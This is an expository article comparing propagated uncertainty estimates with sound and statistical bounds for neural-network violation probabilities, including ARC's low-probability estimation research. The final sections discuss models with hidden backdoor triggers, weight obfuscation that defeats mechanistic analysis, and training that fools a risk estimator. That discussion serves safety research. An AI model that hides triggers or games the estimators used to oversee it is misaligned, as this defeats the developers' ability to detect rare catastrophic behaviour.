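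*Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir, 2024) computes this penalty by passing the Gaussian through the value network with diagonal moment matching. This takes two forward passes, while an earlier method used ten samples. The paper reports that training converged faster on a large set of benchmark tasks and reached about the same final performance.

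Akgül and colleagues also illustrate the accuracy of moment matching, but less convincingly. The uncertainty in the sampled value did not shrink even with 10,000 samples, while moment matching gave a similar mean and a much smaller variance. The spread of the value depends on the network and the predicted state, not on the number of samples, and 10,000 samples should measure it well. Akgül and colleagues present the smaller variance as a sharper estimate, but if the illustration shows that spread, the propagated variance was probably too small, which is the more common error of diagonal propagation. An underestimate makes the penalty too small and the algorithm less cautious than intended, though training can still benefit if the penalty is larger in less certain states.

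Akgül and colleagues drop the covariances because they think keeping them takes too much computation for the empirical benefit. That judgement is about the performance of the trained controller and doesn't show that the variances are right.

Kuang and Lin use a more direct test in their filtering work. Besides measuring the error of the state estimate, they check whether its stated uncertainty is right. One measure is coverage, the share of time steps at which a 95% confidence region contains the true state, which they know because they simulate the system. The filter's propagation rule is not fitted to these scores. They report that their regions contain the true state roughly 95% of the time, better coverage than existing Kalman filters achieve.

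Coverage alone can be misleading, since a filter can have good coverage and a low error and still be worse than it could be. Kuang and Lin therefore prefer the cross entropy, which for a true state x, an estimated mean μ and a covariance Σ is, up to a constant,

½ · log det Σ + ½ · (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The first term penalises large uncertainty, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with the stated uncertainty. The score is lowest on average when Σ matches the actual errors. It is the negative log-likelihood of the true state, the same kind of score as in the regression benchmarks.

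The filter also uses a new measurement at every step to correct its estimate before errors build up, but there is no such correction between layers when computing a violation probability for a deep network.

### Average scores and rare violations

Held-out likelihood is a sensible way to choose between forecasting methods because it penalises forecasts that are often overconfident or needlessly vague. But it is an average over typical data, so rare events barely affect it.

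Suppose a quantity follows a standard normal distribution, except that once in 100,000 cases it comes from a normal distribution with mean 6 and variance 1. A standard normal forecast puts the chance of a value above 5 at 0.29 in a million, but the true chance is 8.7 in a million, about 30 times as high. This error lowers the average log-likelihood by less than 0.0001. The benchmark scores above are too coarse to show such a difference, since they have two decimal places and many have standard errors of 0.01 or more.

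The test sets are also usually too small to contain rare events. Each housing test set has about 51 of the 506 entries, so a 1-in-1,000 event would be missing from 95% of them. Even in the protein data, with about 4,600 test points, a 1-in-100,000 event would appear in fewer than 5% of splits. Thompson and colleagues found the error in the insurance model's tail by comparing it with an exact calculation, not with held-out data.

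A good held-out score is therefore evidence that a method's uncertainty estimates are useful on average for data like the test data. It is almost no evidence that an estimated violation probability of one in a million is right, even to within a factor of a thousand.

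## Methods that do give guaranteed bounds, and what they show about the estimates

Moment propagation passes an approximate distribution through the exact network without bounding the error of the approximation. Two main kinds of method do give sound bounds. One keeps an approximate distribution but proves how far it can be from the true one. The other keeps the exact input distribution and replaces the network with simpler functions that lie above and below it. A sound bound also provides a check on estimates, since any estimate that violates it must be wrong.

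### Discrete approximations with a certified error

Adams and colleagues study networks with Gaussian weights and a fixed input, and measure error in the order-2 Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance moved, over all ways of moving probability mass to turn one distribution into the other. The Wasserstein distance in earlier sections uses the plain average distance instead, and is never larger than the order-2 distance.

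With a fixed input, the first layer's pre-activations are exactly Gaussian. The method then repeats four steps at each hidden layer:

1. If the distribution is a mixture with too many pieces, merge nearby pieces into single Gaussians by moment matching.
2. Choose a finite set of points and move all the probability to the nearest point.
3. Apply the nonlinearity to each point.
4. Apply the next linear layer. Its weights are Gaussian, so each point produces one Gaussian, and the result is a mixture.

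The nonlinearity and the linear layer add no error, because each point passes through both exactly. Merging does add error, and solving a small optimisation problem that finds the best way to pair old pieces with new ones gives a bound on it. For a standard normal, the error from moving probability to points has a formula. The squared distance is a sum over cells, where a cell is the interval of values nearest to one point. Each cell contributes its probability times the sum of the variance inside it and the squared gap between its mean and its point.

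So the method uses moment matching, as ordinary mixture propagation does, but it computes the error of each replacement and carries it forward. To do this it needs a Lipschitz constant for each layer. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. The constant is 1 for a ReLU and 0.25 for a sigmoid. For a linear layer it is the largest factor by which the weight matrix stretches a vector, and for random weights the method uses a root-mean-square version. The certified error then follows the rule

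new error = L × (old error + merging error + discretisation error).

The final error is therefore a sum over layers, where each layer's own error is multiplied by its constant and the constants of all later layers.

Adams and colleagues work through a network with two hidden layers of one neuron each, whose constants are 0.5 and 0.41. With evenly spaced points, they use a mixture of ten Gaussians to guarantee an order-2 distance of at most 0.2. With better-placed points, five Gaussians are enough, and the guaranteed distance falls to 0.12.

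They also prove that enough points and pieces can make the certified error as small as the user likes. The number of points can grow exponentially with layer width, but they find that a few neurons usually account for most of the variance, so many of the others need only one point. In their experiments, the computation grew with depth. When they checked by sampling, small mixtures were usually close to the true distribution, which suggests the certified distances are often much larger than the real ones.

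A single Gaussian approximation does not have the same guarantee, because the true distribution is not Gaussian. For one ReLU with a standard normal input, the order-2 Wasserstein distance between the true output distribution and the moment-matched Gaussian is 0.31, and more computation does not reduce it.

The Wasserstein distances that Kuang and Lin measured against sampled outputs can't replace a certified distance in a proof, since the samples may contain none of the rare outputs that matter.

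### From a distance to a probability

Suppose the true output distribution P and the approximation Q are an order-2 distance w apart. The best way of moving mass pairs each true output Y with an approximate output Y′ so that the average of |Y − Y′|² is w². If Y is in the unsafe set U, then either Y′ is within a distance e of U, or Y and Y′ are more than e apart. By Markov's inequality, they are more than e apart with probability at most w²/e². Therefore

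P(U) ≤ Q(U enlarged by e) + (w/e)².

Proving that a violation probability is at most 10⁻⁶ with e = 0.1 requires w to be at most 10⁻⁴, even if Q gives the enlarged set no probability. With a certified distance of w = 0.12, the last term is 1.44, so the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. Reducing that term to 10⁻⁶ would require e = 120, far more than the spread of the outputs.

Approximating one standard normal neuron to within 10⁻⁴ takes about 16,500 points if they are placed as well as possible, and about 71,000 on the evenly spaced grid that Adams and colleagues analyse. A grid over two such neurons needs more than 500 million points.

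The bound is more useful for moderately rare events. In the ramp network from the counterexamples, the output exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.00135, which covariance propagation estimates as 10⁻⁵³. Suppose we instead replace the standard normal input with 1,000 well-placed points, which are within 0.00165 of the normal distribution and whose outputs we can compute exactly. Each of the network's two linear layers can stretch a distance by up to √2, so w ≤ 0.0033 at the output. With e = 0.1, the points with outputs above 0.4 have a total probability of about 0.0019, and (w/e)² adds 0.0011. This gives a sound upper bound of 0.0030, a little over twice the true value. Part of the excess comes from multiplying the two layers' constants, which allows for a stretch of 2 even though the network's slope never exceeds 1.

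A higher-order distance can help with very rare events. If w is the order-6 distance, the last term becomes (w/e)⁶, so a guarantee of 10⁻⁶ with e = 0.1 needs only w ≤ 0.01. Reaching that distance for one standard normal neuron takes roughly 300 points. But the formulas Adams and colleagues use to bound the merging error are for order 2.

### Steep functions and rarely visited inputs

Bounds based on a Lipschitz constant can be loose because the constant describes the steepest part of a function, even if the input almost never reaches it. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025) reduce this looseness in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*. Their method covers functions in general, including systems whose state passes through the same function at every time step, and their theorems hold for any order of Wasserstein distance.

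They also replace the input distribution with points c₁, c₂ and so on, where the cell around cₖ has probability πₖ. For each point they find numbers αₖ and βₖ such that

|f(x) − f(cₖ)|² ≤ αₖ·|x − cₖ|² + βₖ.

Let θ be the error left over from earlier steps and θ_d the error from the new discretisation. After f, the order-2 distance is at most

√(α_max·(θ + θ_d)² + sum of πₖβₖ),

where α_max is the largest of the αₖ. Setting every βₖ to zero and every αₖ to L² gives back the Lipschitz rule, L(θ + θ_d).

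Other choices can give a tighter bound. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 0.25, at zero, but its output at any point differs from its output at 5 by at most 0.13 times the distance from 5. The change over a steep stretch can also go into βₖ, which contributes to the bound only in proportion to the cell's probability. Figueiredo and colleagues find that their bound can be orders of magnitude smaller than the Lipschitz one, although the two are equal for linear functions.

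This also works for a step function, which has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps. For example, the rare switch outputs 1 when its standard normal input exceeds 3. Suppose we replace the input with 1,000 well-placed points. If the input distribution is known exactly, the inequality only has to hold inside each cell. The switch is constant in every cell except the one containing 3, which has probability about 0.00009, so w is about 0.009. Enlarging the unsafe set by 0.49 then gives a sound upper bound of about 0.0017 on the chance that the output exceeds 0.5, close to the true 0.00135.

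In later layers the input distribution is known only to within θ. The inequality then has to hold for every x, which makes the bound looser.

### Linear bounds on the network

The other approach leaves the input distribution alone and simplifies the network. Let a positive output mean "safe", and suppose that f(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in some region D. A violation can then happen only if a·X + b is zero or negative, or if X falls outside D, so

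p ≤ P(a·X + b ≤ 0) + P(X outside D).

If X is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, then a·X + b is exactly Gaussian, and P(a·X + b ≤ 0) = Φ(−(a·μ + b)/√(aᵀΣa)). This calculation resembles the last step of moment propagation, but it assumes nothing about the distribution of the network's output. A linear function that lies above f gives a lower bound on p in the same way.

To find a and b, software first bounds each pre-activation over D. If a pre-activation y stays between l < 0 and u > 0, its ReLU lies on or below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and on or above both the line 0 and the line y. The software then works backwards from the output, replacing each such ReLU with one of these lines. For a lower bound on f, it uses a lower line where a neuron's weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative. ReLUs that are always on or always off over D need no replacement.

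Weng and colleagues introduced this way of bounding probabilities in 2019 with PROVEN. According to Wang and Tsiotras, PROVEN scales better than any other analytical method before their own. It is sound, but it is not complete because its bounds may be too loose to settle a question.

These bounds can be very loose, as the ramp network shows. Its output is max(0, X − 2.5) − max(0, X − 3.5), a violation is an output above 0.5, and D can be the interval from −5 to 5. The upper line for the first ReLU is 0.25(X + 5), and the lower line for the second is 0. The output is therefore at most 0.25(X + 5), which exceeds 0.5 whenever X is above −3. The resulting bound on p is 0.9987, which is sound but too loose to be useful.

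Treating the two states of the first neuron separately fixes this. If the neuron is off, X is below 2.5, the output is zero, and there is no violation. If it is on, its output is exactly X − 2.5, so the network's output is at most X − 2.5 and exceeds 0.5 only if X exceeds 3. The bound is then P(X > 3) plus the probability of falling outside D, which is 0.00135 + 0.0000006.

### BaB-prob: speed and scale

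BaB-prob automates this splitting. It keeps a list of cases, each defined by the states of some neurons, with a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the case occurs and the output is safe. At each step it picks the case with the largest gap between its bounds, splits it by the state of one more neuron, and recomputes the bounds. Adding up the bounds for all the cases gives bounds on the total probability of a safe output. The program stops when the total lower bound reaches the required level η or the total upper bound falls below it. A ReLU network has finitely many neurons, so the bounds would eventually meet, and Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method is sound and complete.

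They tested it with η = 0.95, so each question was whether the violation probability was at most 5%. Each question had a limit of 120 seconds on one graphics card. The table shows the share of questions each method settled, with the average time for the better of BaB-prob's two versions. Input splitting divides the input region instead of the neurons' states. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

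| Network | PROVEN | Input splitting | BaB-prob | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2 layers of 256 | 70% | 33% | 100% | 0.25 s |
| Handwritten digits, 10 layers of 1,024 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 65 s |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), 10 layers of 1,024 | 50% | 43% | 100% | 7 s |
| Small photographs, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 33% | 85 s |
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | 10% | 92% | 48% | 64 s |

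PROVEN took 0.05 seconds or less on all of these networks. Input splitting did best with five inputs but poorly on images, which have hundreds or thousands.

These results are far from a guarantee about rare failures. Wang and Tsiotras used very little noise. For the digits, 99.7% of it fell within 0.02 of the image, or about 0.0007 per pixel if every pixel has equal noise. They also cut off the noise beyond that distance, so a guarantee for the full Gaussian would have to add 0.003 to the violation probability. That addition is easy to reduce for images, because in 784 dimensions a ball about 5% wider contains all but one millionth of the noise, but a wider ball makes the linear bounds looser.

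The larger limitation is that Wang and Tsiotras's published verdicts are statistical bounds. The probability that a Gaussian satisfies one linear condition has an exact formula, but after several splits the method needs the probability that many conditions hold at once, which has no simple formula. They estimated each of these probabilities from 100,000 random draws. More than 99.5% of the verdicts reached a confidence above 99.99%.

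Plain sampling can provide the same kind of guarantee at this level. If 180 independent runs of the network produce no violation, p is below 5% with 99.99% confidence. Linear bounds would have an advantage if the Gaussian probabilities were computed exactly, but Wang and Tsiotras say this can take too long in high dimensions.

Sampling can also help find a sound bound without being part of the proof. In their work on probabilistic hulls, Li and colleagues use samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, fit regression trees to the samples to decide how to subdivide the input space, and compute a guaranteed range from the pieces. Poorly placed samples should widen that range without making it invalid.

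### Enclosing the whole output distribution

Kofnov and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the output's entire cumulative distribution function F(y), the probability that the output is at most y. If a violation is an output above t, its probability is p = 1 − F(t), so the bounds on F also bound p for every threshold t.

For a ReLU network, F can be computed exactly when the input density is a polynomial on each of finitely many pieces. Other networks are bounded using two ReLU networks, one never below the original and one never above it. Where an activation function such as tanh curves upwards, straight lines joining points on the curve lie above it and tangent lines lie below. Where it curves downwards, the tangent lines lie above and the joining lines below. With ten segments for each curved stretch, the two networks were almost indistinguishable from a tanh network trained on the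 iris data. An arbitrary input density is similarly bounded above and below by constants on many small pieces of the input space.

The bounds converge to the true F as the pieces get smaller. The construction also covers softmax and products by rewriting them as sequences of simpler operations. The input must lie in a bounded box, so with Gaussian noise the bounds must again account for the probability outside the box.

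Computation limits the method to small problems. The largest network whose size Kofnov and colleagues report has layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons, and no test had more than three random inputs. For a network of this size, the growth formula for the number of linear regions gives about 33,000 (32³) with one random input, a billion with two and 35 trillion with three. Actual networks can have far fewer regions, but the growth rules out this method for images with noise in every pixel.

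### Testing estimates against the enclosure

Kofnov and colleagues used their bounds to check two kinds of estimate. One came from running the network on 100 million random inputs. The other came from Krapf and colleagues' 2024 method, which also uses the linear regions of a ReLU network. This method divides the input space into bins, treats the input density as constant in each bin, and maps the bins through the network to build a histogram of the output. Krapf and colleagues had judged their histogram by how closely it matched a large random sample, which they treated as the truth.

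The test used three small datasets. For the diabetes data, Kofnov and colleagues added Gaussian noise to one randomly chosen input of each test case. For the iris and wine data, they deleted a quarter or half of the test values and represented the missing ones with Gaussian mixtures, as Krapf and colleagues had done. They then counted the points on a grid of output values where the estimate of F was outside the bounds. The table shows the averages for four of the settings.

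| Data | Random inputs | Average gap between bounds | Grid points | Outside: 100 million samples | Outside: Krapf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1 | 0.013 | 20 | 7 | 18 |
| Iris, 25% missing | 1 | 0.010 | 8,000 | 1,093 | 1,604 |
| Wine, 25% missing | 3 | 0.00008 | 8,000 | 1,324 | 2,516 |
| Wine, 50% missing | 3 | 0.066 | 8,000 | 550 | 797 |

In every setting tested, the histogram method fell outside the bounds more often on average than sampling did, but the counts varied widely. On the iris data with half the values missing and one random input, it was outside at 500 points on average, with a median of only 4.

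An estimate outside the bounds is certainly wrong, but the count does not show by how much. With 100 million samples, the standard error of the estimate of F is at most 0.00005. In the wine test with a quarter of the values missing, the average gap between the bounds was only 0.00008, so chance alone would put some sampled estimates outside. Kofnov and colleagues give the same explanation for flat parts of F, where their bounds are so tight that a tiny error puts an estimate outside them. The result is therefore weak evidence against sampling as a practical method, but it does show that even a very large sample does not give a guaranteed bound and cannot reliably measure errors smaller than its own.

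Kofnov and colleagues did not test moment propagation, but enclosures like theirs could expose some of its errors. For one ReLU with a standard normal input, the matched Gaussian puts 25% of its probability on negative outputs, and an enclosure with a gap of 0.013, the average in the diabetes test, would easily detect this. The Gaussian also underestimates the probability of outputs above 3 by a factor of more than 300, but the absolute difference is only about a tenth of 0.013. An enclosure with that gap at 3 could contain both values, so detecting this error would take much tighter bounds in the tail.

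## How estimates come to be read as verification

A proved bound and a propagated estimate can both appear in a paper as one small number, so readers have to use the surrounding text to tell which it is. Authors rarely claim outright that a propagated Gaussian verifies a network. More often, a reader takes a word that accurately describes one step of the calculation and applies it to the final result.

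### Words that describe one layer

A calculation is "analytic" if it uses a formula instead of sampling, and "closed-form" if the formula uses only standard functions. In papers on moment matching, "exact" usually means that the formula gives the true mean and covariance of a layer's output when the layer's input is Gaussian. "Deterministic" means that a second run returns the same number. A method can fit all four descriptions and still give a violation probability that is too high or too low.

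"Deterministic" is especially easy to misread. Monte Carlo estimates vary a little from run to run and come with a standard error, so their uncertainty is visible. A propagated estimate is the same on every run and has no error bar. For the rare switch, the method returns 3 × 10⁻⁴² every time, but the true probability is 0.00135.

Some authors also use words like "certify" more loosely than verification researchers do. Kuang and Lin say that one task of moment matching is to "certify that the true post-activation distribution is approximately Gaussian". But their theorem gives only a rate, whereas a certificate would normally state the error for a particular network.

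The word "bound" can mislead in a similar way. Variational training maximises the evidence lower bound, which is a true lower bound on the log-probability the model gives to the data, provided its average log-likelihood term is exact. If moment propagation approximates that term, the computed value can exceed the log-probability but is still called a lower bound.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes "deduction–projection" estimators, which alternate between computing one step exactly (deduction) and simplifying the result (projection). Moment matching fits this description, and all of its unproved error comes from the projections.

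### Average robustness and worst-case robustness

"Robustness" can mean that a network rarely fails under random noise, or that no perturbation up to a given size makes it fail. A network can meet the first standard and fall far short of the second. Suppose a classifier's safety score is 10 plus the sum of the noise in 784 pixels, where a negative score is a violation and the noise in each pixel is independent and uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum has a standard deviation of 1.6, so random noise causes a violation about 3 times in 10 billion. But an attacker can cause one by darkening every pixel by 0.013.

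The layer-by-layer calculation in moment propagation adds to the confusion because it resembles interval bound propagation, a standard verification method. Interval bound propagation starts with an interval for each input value and computes, one layer at a time, an interval that contains every value each neuron can take. The final interval must therefore contain every possible output, though it may be very wide.

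Interval propagation and diagonal propagation both carry two numbers per neuron, and in a linear layer the centre of an interval and the mean of a Gaussian follow the same formula. They compute the spread differently, since interval propagation adds absolute values and diagonal propagation adds variances. If a neuron sums 100 inputs that each lie between −1 and 1, interval propagation gives a range from −100 to 100. If the inputs are independent and uniform, the sum has a standard deviation of 5.8, and three standard deviations give a range from −17 to 17. Nearly all random draws fall in the narrower range, but setting every input to 1 gives 100.

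### Misclassification under Gaussian noise

In a short passage on possible extensions, Kuang and Lin consider a classifier whose input has Gaussian noise. The probability that a wrong class outscores the correct one is the average of a step function of the difference between the two scores. They write that this probability "can be solved using moment matching".

The first part of this is an identity that holds for any network. Moment matching then computes the mean m and standard deviation s of the score difference and returns Φ(m/s), which is exact for a linear classifier. With hidden layers, the score difference is generally not Gaussian, so Φ(m/s) is only an estimate. For the ramp built from two ReLUs, it is too low by about 50 orders of magnitude.

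The formula also covers only one wrong class. A digit classifier has nine, and the sum of their probabilities bounds the total chance of an error only if none of them is an underestimate.

The rest of the paper is careful about this. Kuang and Lin distinguish finding a whole network's output distribution from finding one layer's moments, and they claim exact formulas only for the moments. They also say that the method cannot be exact for all multi-layer networks, and they construct one on which it fails. But "estimated" would have been more accurate than "solved" in the remark about misclassification, and someone who reads only that remark and the word "Exact" in the title could easily conclude that the method computes error rates exactly.

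### Bounds that are true on average

Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues (2019) wanted narrower intervals than interval bound propagation gives, because very wide intervals make robust training difficult. The abstract of their paper, *Probabilistically True and Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training*, describes the new intervals as "true bounds with overwhelming probability".

The method replaces each ReLU with a fixed switch. If a pre-activation could be positive for some allowed input, the neuron passes its value through unchanged, even when that value is negative. Otherwise the neuron outputs zero. The network is then linear over the allowed inputs, and its smallest and largest outputs have a simple formula.

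The resulting interval need not contain the network's real outputs. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals |x|. If x lies between −1 and 1, either neuron could be positive, so the method treats both as active and replaces the sum with x − x = 0. Its interval is the single point 0, but the true outputs run from 0 to 1. Interval bound propagation gives 0 to 2, which is wider than necessary but contains every true output.

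The theorem in the paper compares averages over networks with random Gaussian weights. For a large enough number of inputs, the method's average upper limit is at least the average true maximum, and its average lower limit is at most the average true minimum. This does not show that the interval is right for most networks. If the upper limit were 3 too high for half of the networks and 1 too low for the rest, it would be 1 too high on average but still fail for half of them.

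The proof also relies on moment matching. It treats the first layer's output as Gaussian, citing the central limit theorem, and applies the ReLU moment formulas. It then uses the mean plus m standard deviations in place of the true maximum, for a "sufficiently large" m. But the maximum over a box of inputs can be many standard deviations above the mean. For a sum of n independent inputs, each uniform on the same interval, the maximum is √(3n) standard deviations above the mean, or 96 for the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph.

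So m has to grow roughly as √n, but the last step of the proof lets n grow while m stays fixed. If m grows too, both sides of the final comparison grow in proportion to n, and making n larger no longer settles which is bigger. The conclusion may still be true, but this argument doesn't establish it.

Alsubaihi and colleagues acknowledged much of this. In the first version's appendix, they wrote that with two inputs the intervals are "far from being true". A later version, *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training* (Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues, 2019), weakened the claim to "true bounds in expectation" and made the step involving m an explicit assumption. They also warn that the intervals can be much worse than those from interval bound propagation if the weights are not Gaussian, but they describe this only as looseness. The |x| example shows that the intervals can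 also be too narrow, which matters more for safety.

Another test compared the intervals with the exact ranges from a solver, on a network trained to read handwritten digits. For perturbations of up to 0.01 and 0.02 per pixel, the intervals contained the whole true range for all 100 test images. At 0.03 they contained 97% of it on average and 63.5% in the worst case. They were about 15 times narrower than those from interval bound propagation. This is good evidence that the method estimates the range well on such a network, but the caption overstates the result by calling the intervals a "super set" of the true ones.

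The later version's survey of related work discusses CLEVER, a 2018 method that estimates a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer. A proved lower bound of 0.1 would mean that no smaller perturbation can change the answer, but an estimated bound of 0.1 might be too high, and a perturbation of 0.08 might change it.

### Four kinds of answer

The table sets out the four kinds of answer by what would show each to be wrong, for a violation probability p.

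| Kind of answer | What it asserts | What would refute it | Example method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | p equals this number | A proof that p has any other value | Integrating over the linear regions of a small ReLU network |
| Sound bound | p is at most this number | A proof that p is larger, which would expose an error in the derivation or the software | Linear bounds on the network |
| Statistical bound | A procedure that errs at most, say, 5% of the time gave this upper limit | Evidence that the procedure errs more often, for instance because its runs are not independent | The rule of three |
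| Estimate | p is near this number | Nothing, unless it comes with a stated accuracy; heavy sampling or a sound bound can then show that the error is larger | Moment propagation |

A single wrong answer refutes a claim of soundness but not a claim of 95% confidence. An estimate with no stated accuracy is the hardest to refute, because its author can always call an error unusually large.

Several questions help to place a published violation probability:

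- Is the probability over random inputs, random weights, or both, and who chose that distribution?
- If the paper calls the number a bound, does the theorem cover this network's trained weights, or only an average over random ones?
- At which steps does a simpler distribution replace the true one, and does the paper prove how much error each replacement adds?
- If sampling was the check, did it use enough runs to see the event many times?
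- Does the number cover every way to fail, or only one wrong class?
- Could training or an attacker have chosen the weights in a way that makes the estimate low?

### The case for estimates

The Alignment Research Center deliberately works on estimates because proofs about large networks may be out of reach. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* starts with an estimate from number theory, the number of twin primes (primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13) below N. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if x and x + 2 are prime independently, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs. A proof would be much harder, because it would have to rule out every possible connection between the two events.

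The default is to presume independence, which means multiplying the probabilities of two events unless there is a reason to think they are related. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) notes that the mathematician Terence Tao used this presumption in 2012 to argue for the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory.

Christiano and colleagues point out that treating the primality of neighboring numbers as independent predicts, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. But one number in each such pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. The calculated probability accounts for chance but not for an overlooked connection between the numbers. Similarly, a violation probability computed by moment propagation doesn't account for the possibility that the Gaussian assumption is wrong.

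Correct information can make an estimate worse. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Correcting for this fact alone doubles the estimated number of twin primes, while all known corrections together raise it by about 30%. If the fully corrected figure is right, the first correction moves the estimate from about 25% too low to about 50% too high. A new sound bound can never make the result worse, because one can always keep the tighter of two bounds.

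The Center's safety argument concerns failures too rare to find by sampling. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write an input that convinces it of this, but an analysis of the network's internals might find the branch that causes the bad behavior without triggering it.

In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) explain how much sampling such an analysis could avoid. If an output is catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating each condition's probability separately would take about 3 million in total.

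The post's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has an estimator that matches or beats random sampling when given a short explanation of the particular network's structure. Its squared error should be no larger than that of random sampling with the same computing time. The estimator has to achieve this on average over a whole family of questions about the network, because the explanation could otherwise contain the answer.

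The estimator must also be "mechanistic". This term has no formal definition, but roughly it means that the estimator may not assume unchecked cases resemble checked ones. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer gives the example of a function that is 1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose someone evaluates it at 1,000 numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) and the values sum to 20. Sampling estimates the average over all numbers below 2³⁰ as 20/1,000, or 0.02. A mechanistic estimator that assumes the unchecked values average zero gets 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. Winer adds that this sort of estimator "could have terrible performance" if its assumptions are wrong.

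The argument for the principle is that if a network's average output differs from a simple estimate by more than chance allows, some structure must cause the difference, and an explanation can describe that structure. The Center hopes that an estimator that always does at least as well as sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

Most of the evidence so far comes from random networks, where cumulant propagation has beaten sampling when the networks are wide and shallow enough. In *ARC progress update*, the Alignment Research Center writes that it does not expect the method to work for two-layer networks with a trained second layer, because the largest cumulants are not necessarily the low-order ones. Hilton said that the principle had not been demonstrated in realistic transformers. In experiments on small transformers, the team first modelled the output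 scores as Gaussian and found that this did not capture the tails.

On 4 December 2026, the Center reported that a stronger conjecture had failed. Under this conjecture, there is always some mechanistic estimator whose squared error, summed over N, has a finite total. Sampling has no finite total, because its squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The estimator's error would therefore shrink slightly faster than 1/N. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes about six months of work that produced such estimators for several problems. An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample, and the Center checked it in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs.

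Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues say that the counterexample leaves the matching sampling principle intact and lowers their confidence in it only slightly. This seems fair because matching sampling is a weaker requirement than beating it. But the result removes one hope of replacing "mechanistic" with a property that a computer can check. It also shows that a conjecture about estimators can hold in several worked cases and still be false in general.

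### The verifier's reply

A verifier can object that someone may have deliberately created the case in which an unproved estimate fails. In the example with three conditions, the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ assumes that the conditions are independent. Without that assumption, the three probabilities imply only that the catastrophe has probability at most one in a million, since all three conditions can't hold together more often than any one of them holds. If a hidden trigger turns on all three together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

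This can happen without anyone intending it. The example with a rare switch showed that training a model to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe, as the Center plans, may make the estimate wrong without lowering the actual chance.

Deliberate concealment is even harder to deal with. Winer writes that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that reading its code reveals nothing beyond its input-output behaviour. Winer says standard mechanistic analysis would be "hopeless in the worst case" if someone did this to a network's weights. The Center proposes watching the training process and recording each structure as it forms. That could work for a developer monitoring its own training, but not for someone who downloads finished weights from a stranger.

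Another weak point is that the Center's post does not require the estimator to be able to check that its explanation is true. It argues that this is acceptable because the explanation comes from a process that observed training, and because the accuracy guarantee is an average over the randomness of training. By contrast, a checker can confirm a proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

Sound methods also struggle with concealed triggers, but they fail in a safer way. A sound verifier that can't analyse a scrambled network returns a useless bound, such as p ≤ 1, so the user knows the question is still open. An estimator in the same position may return a probability of one in a billion, with no sign that its analysis failed.

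Defenders of estimation can answer that a bound of p ≤ 1 doesn't help decide whether to release a model. The sound methods described above work for small networks and small amounts of noise, and none comes close to a useful bound on rare catastrophes in a large language model. A developer who rejects every unproved estimate will probably rely on ordinary testing instead, which would miss Hilton's 2032 trigger too.
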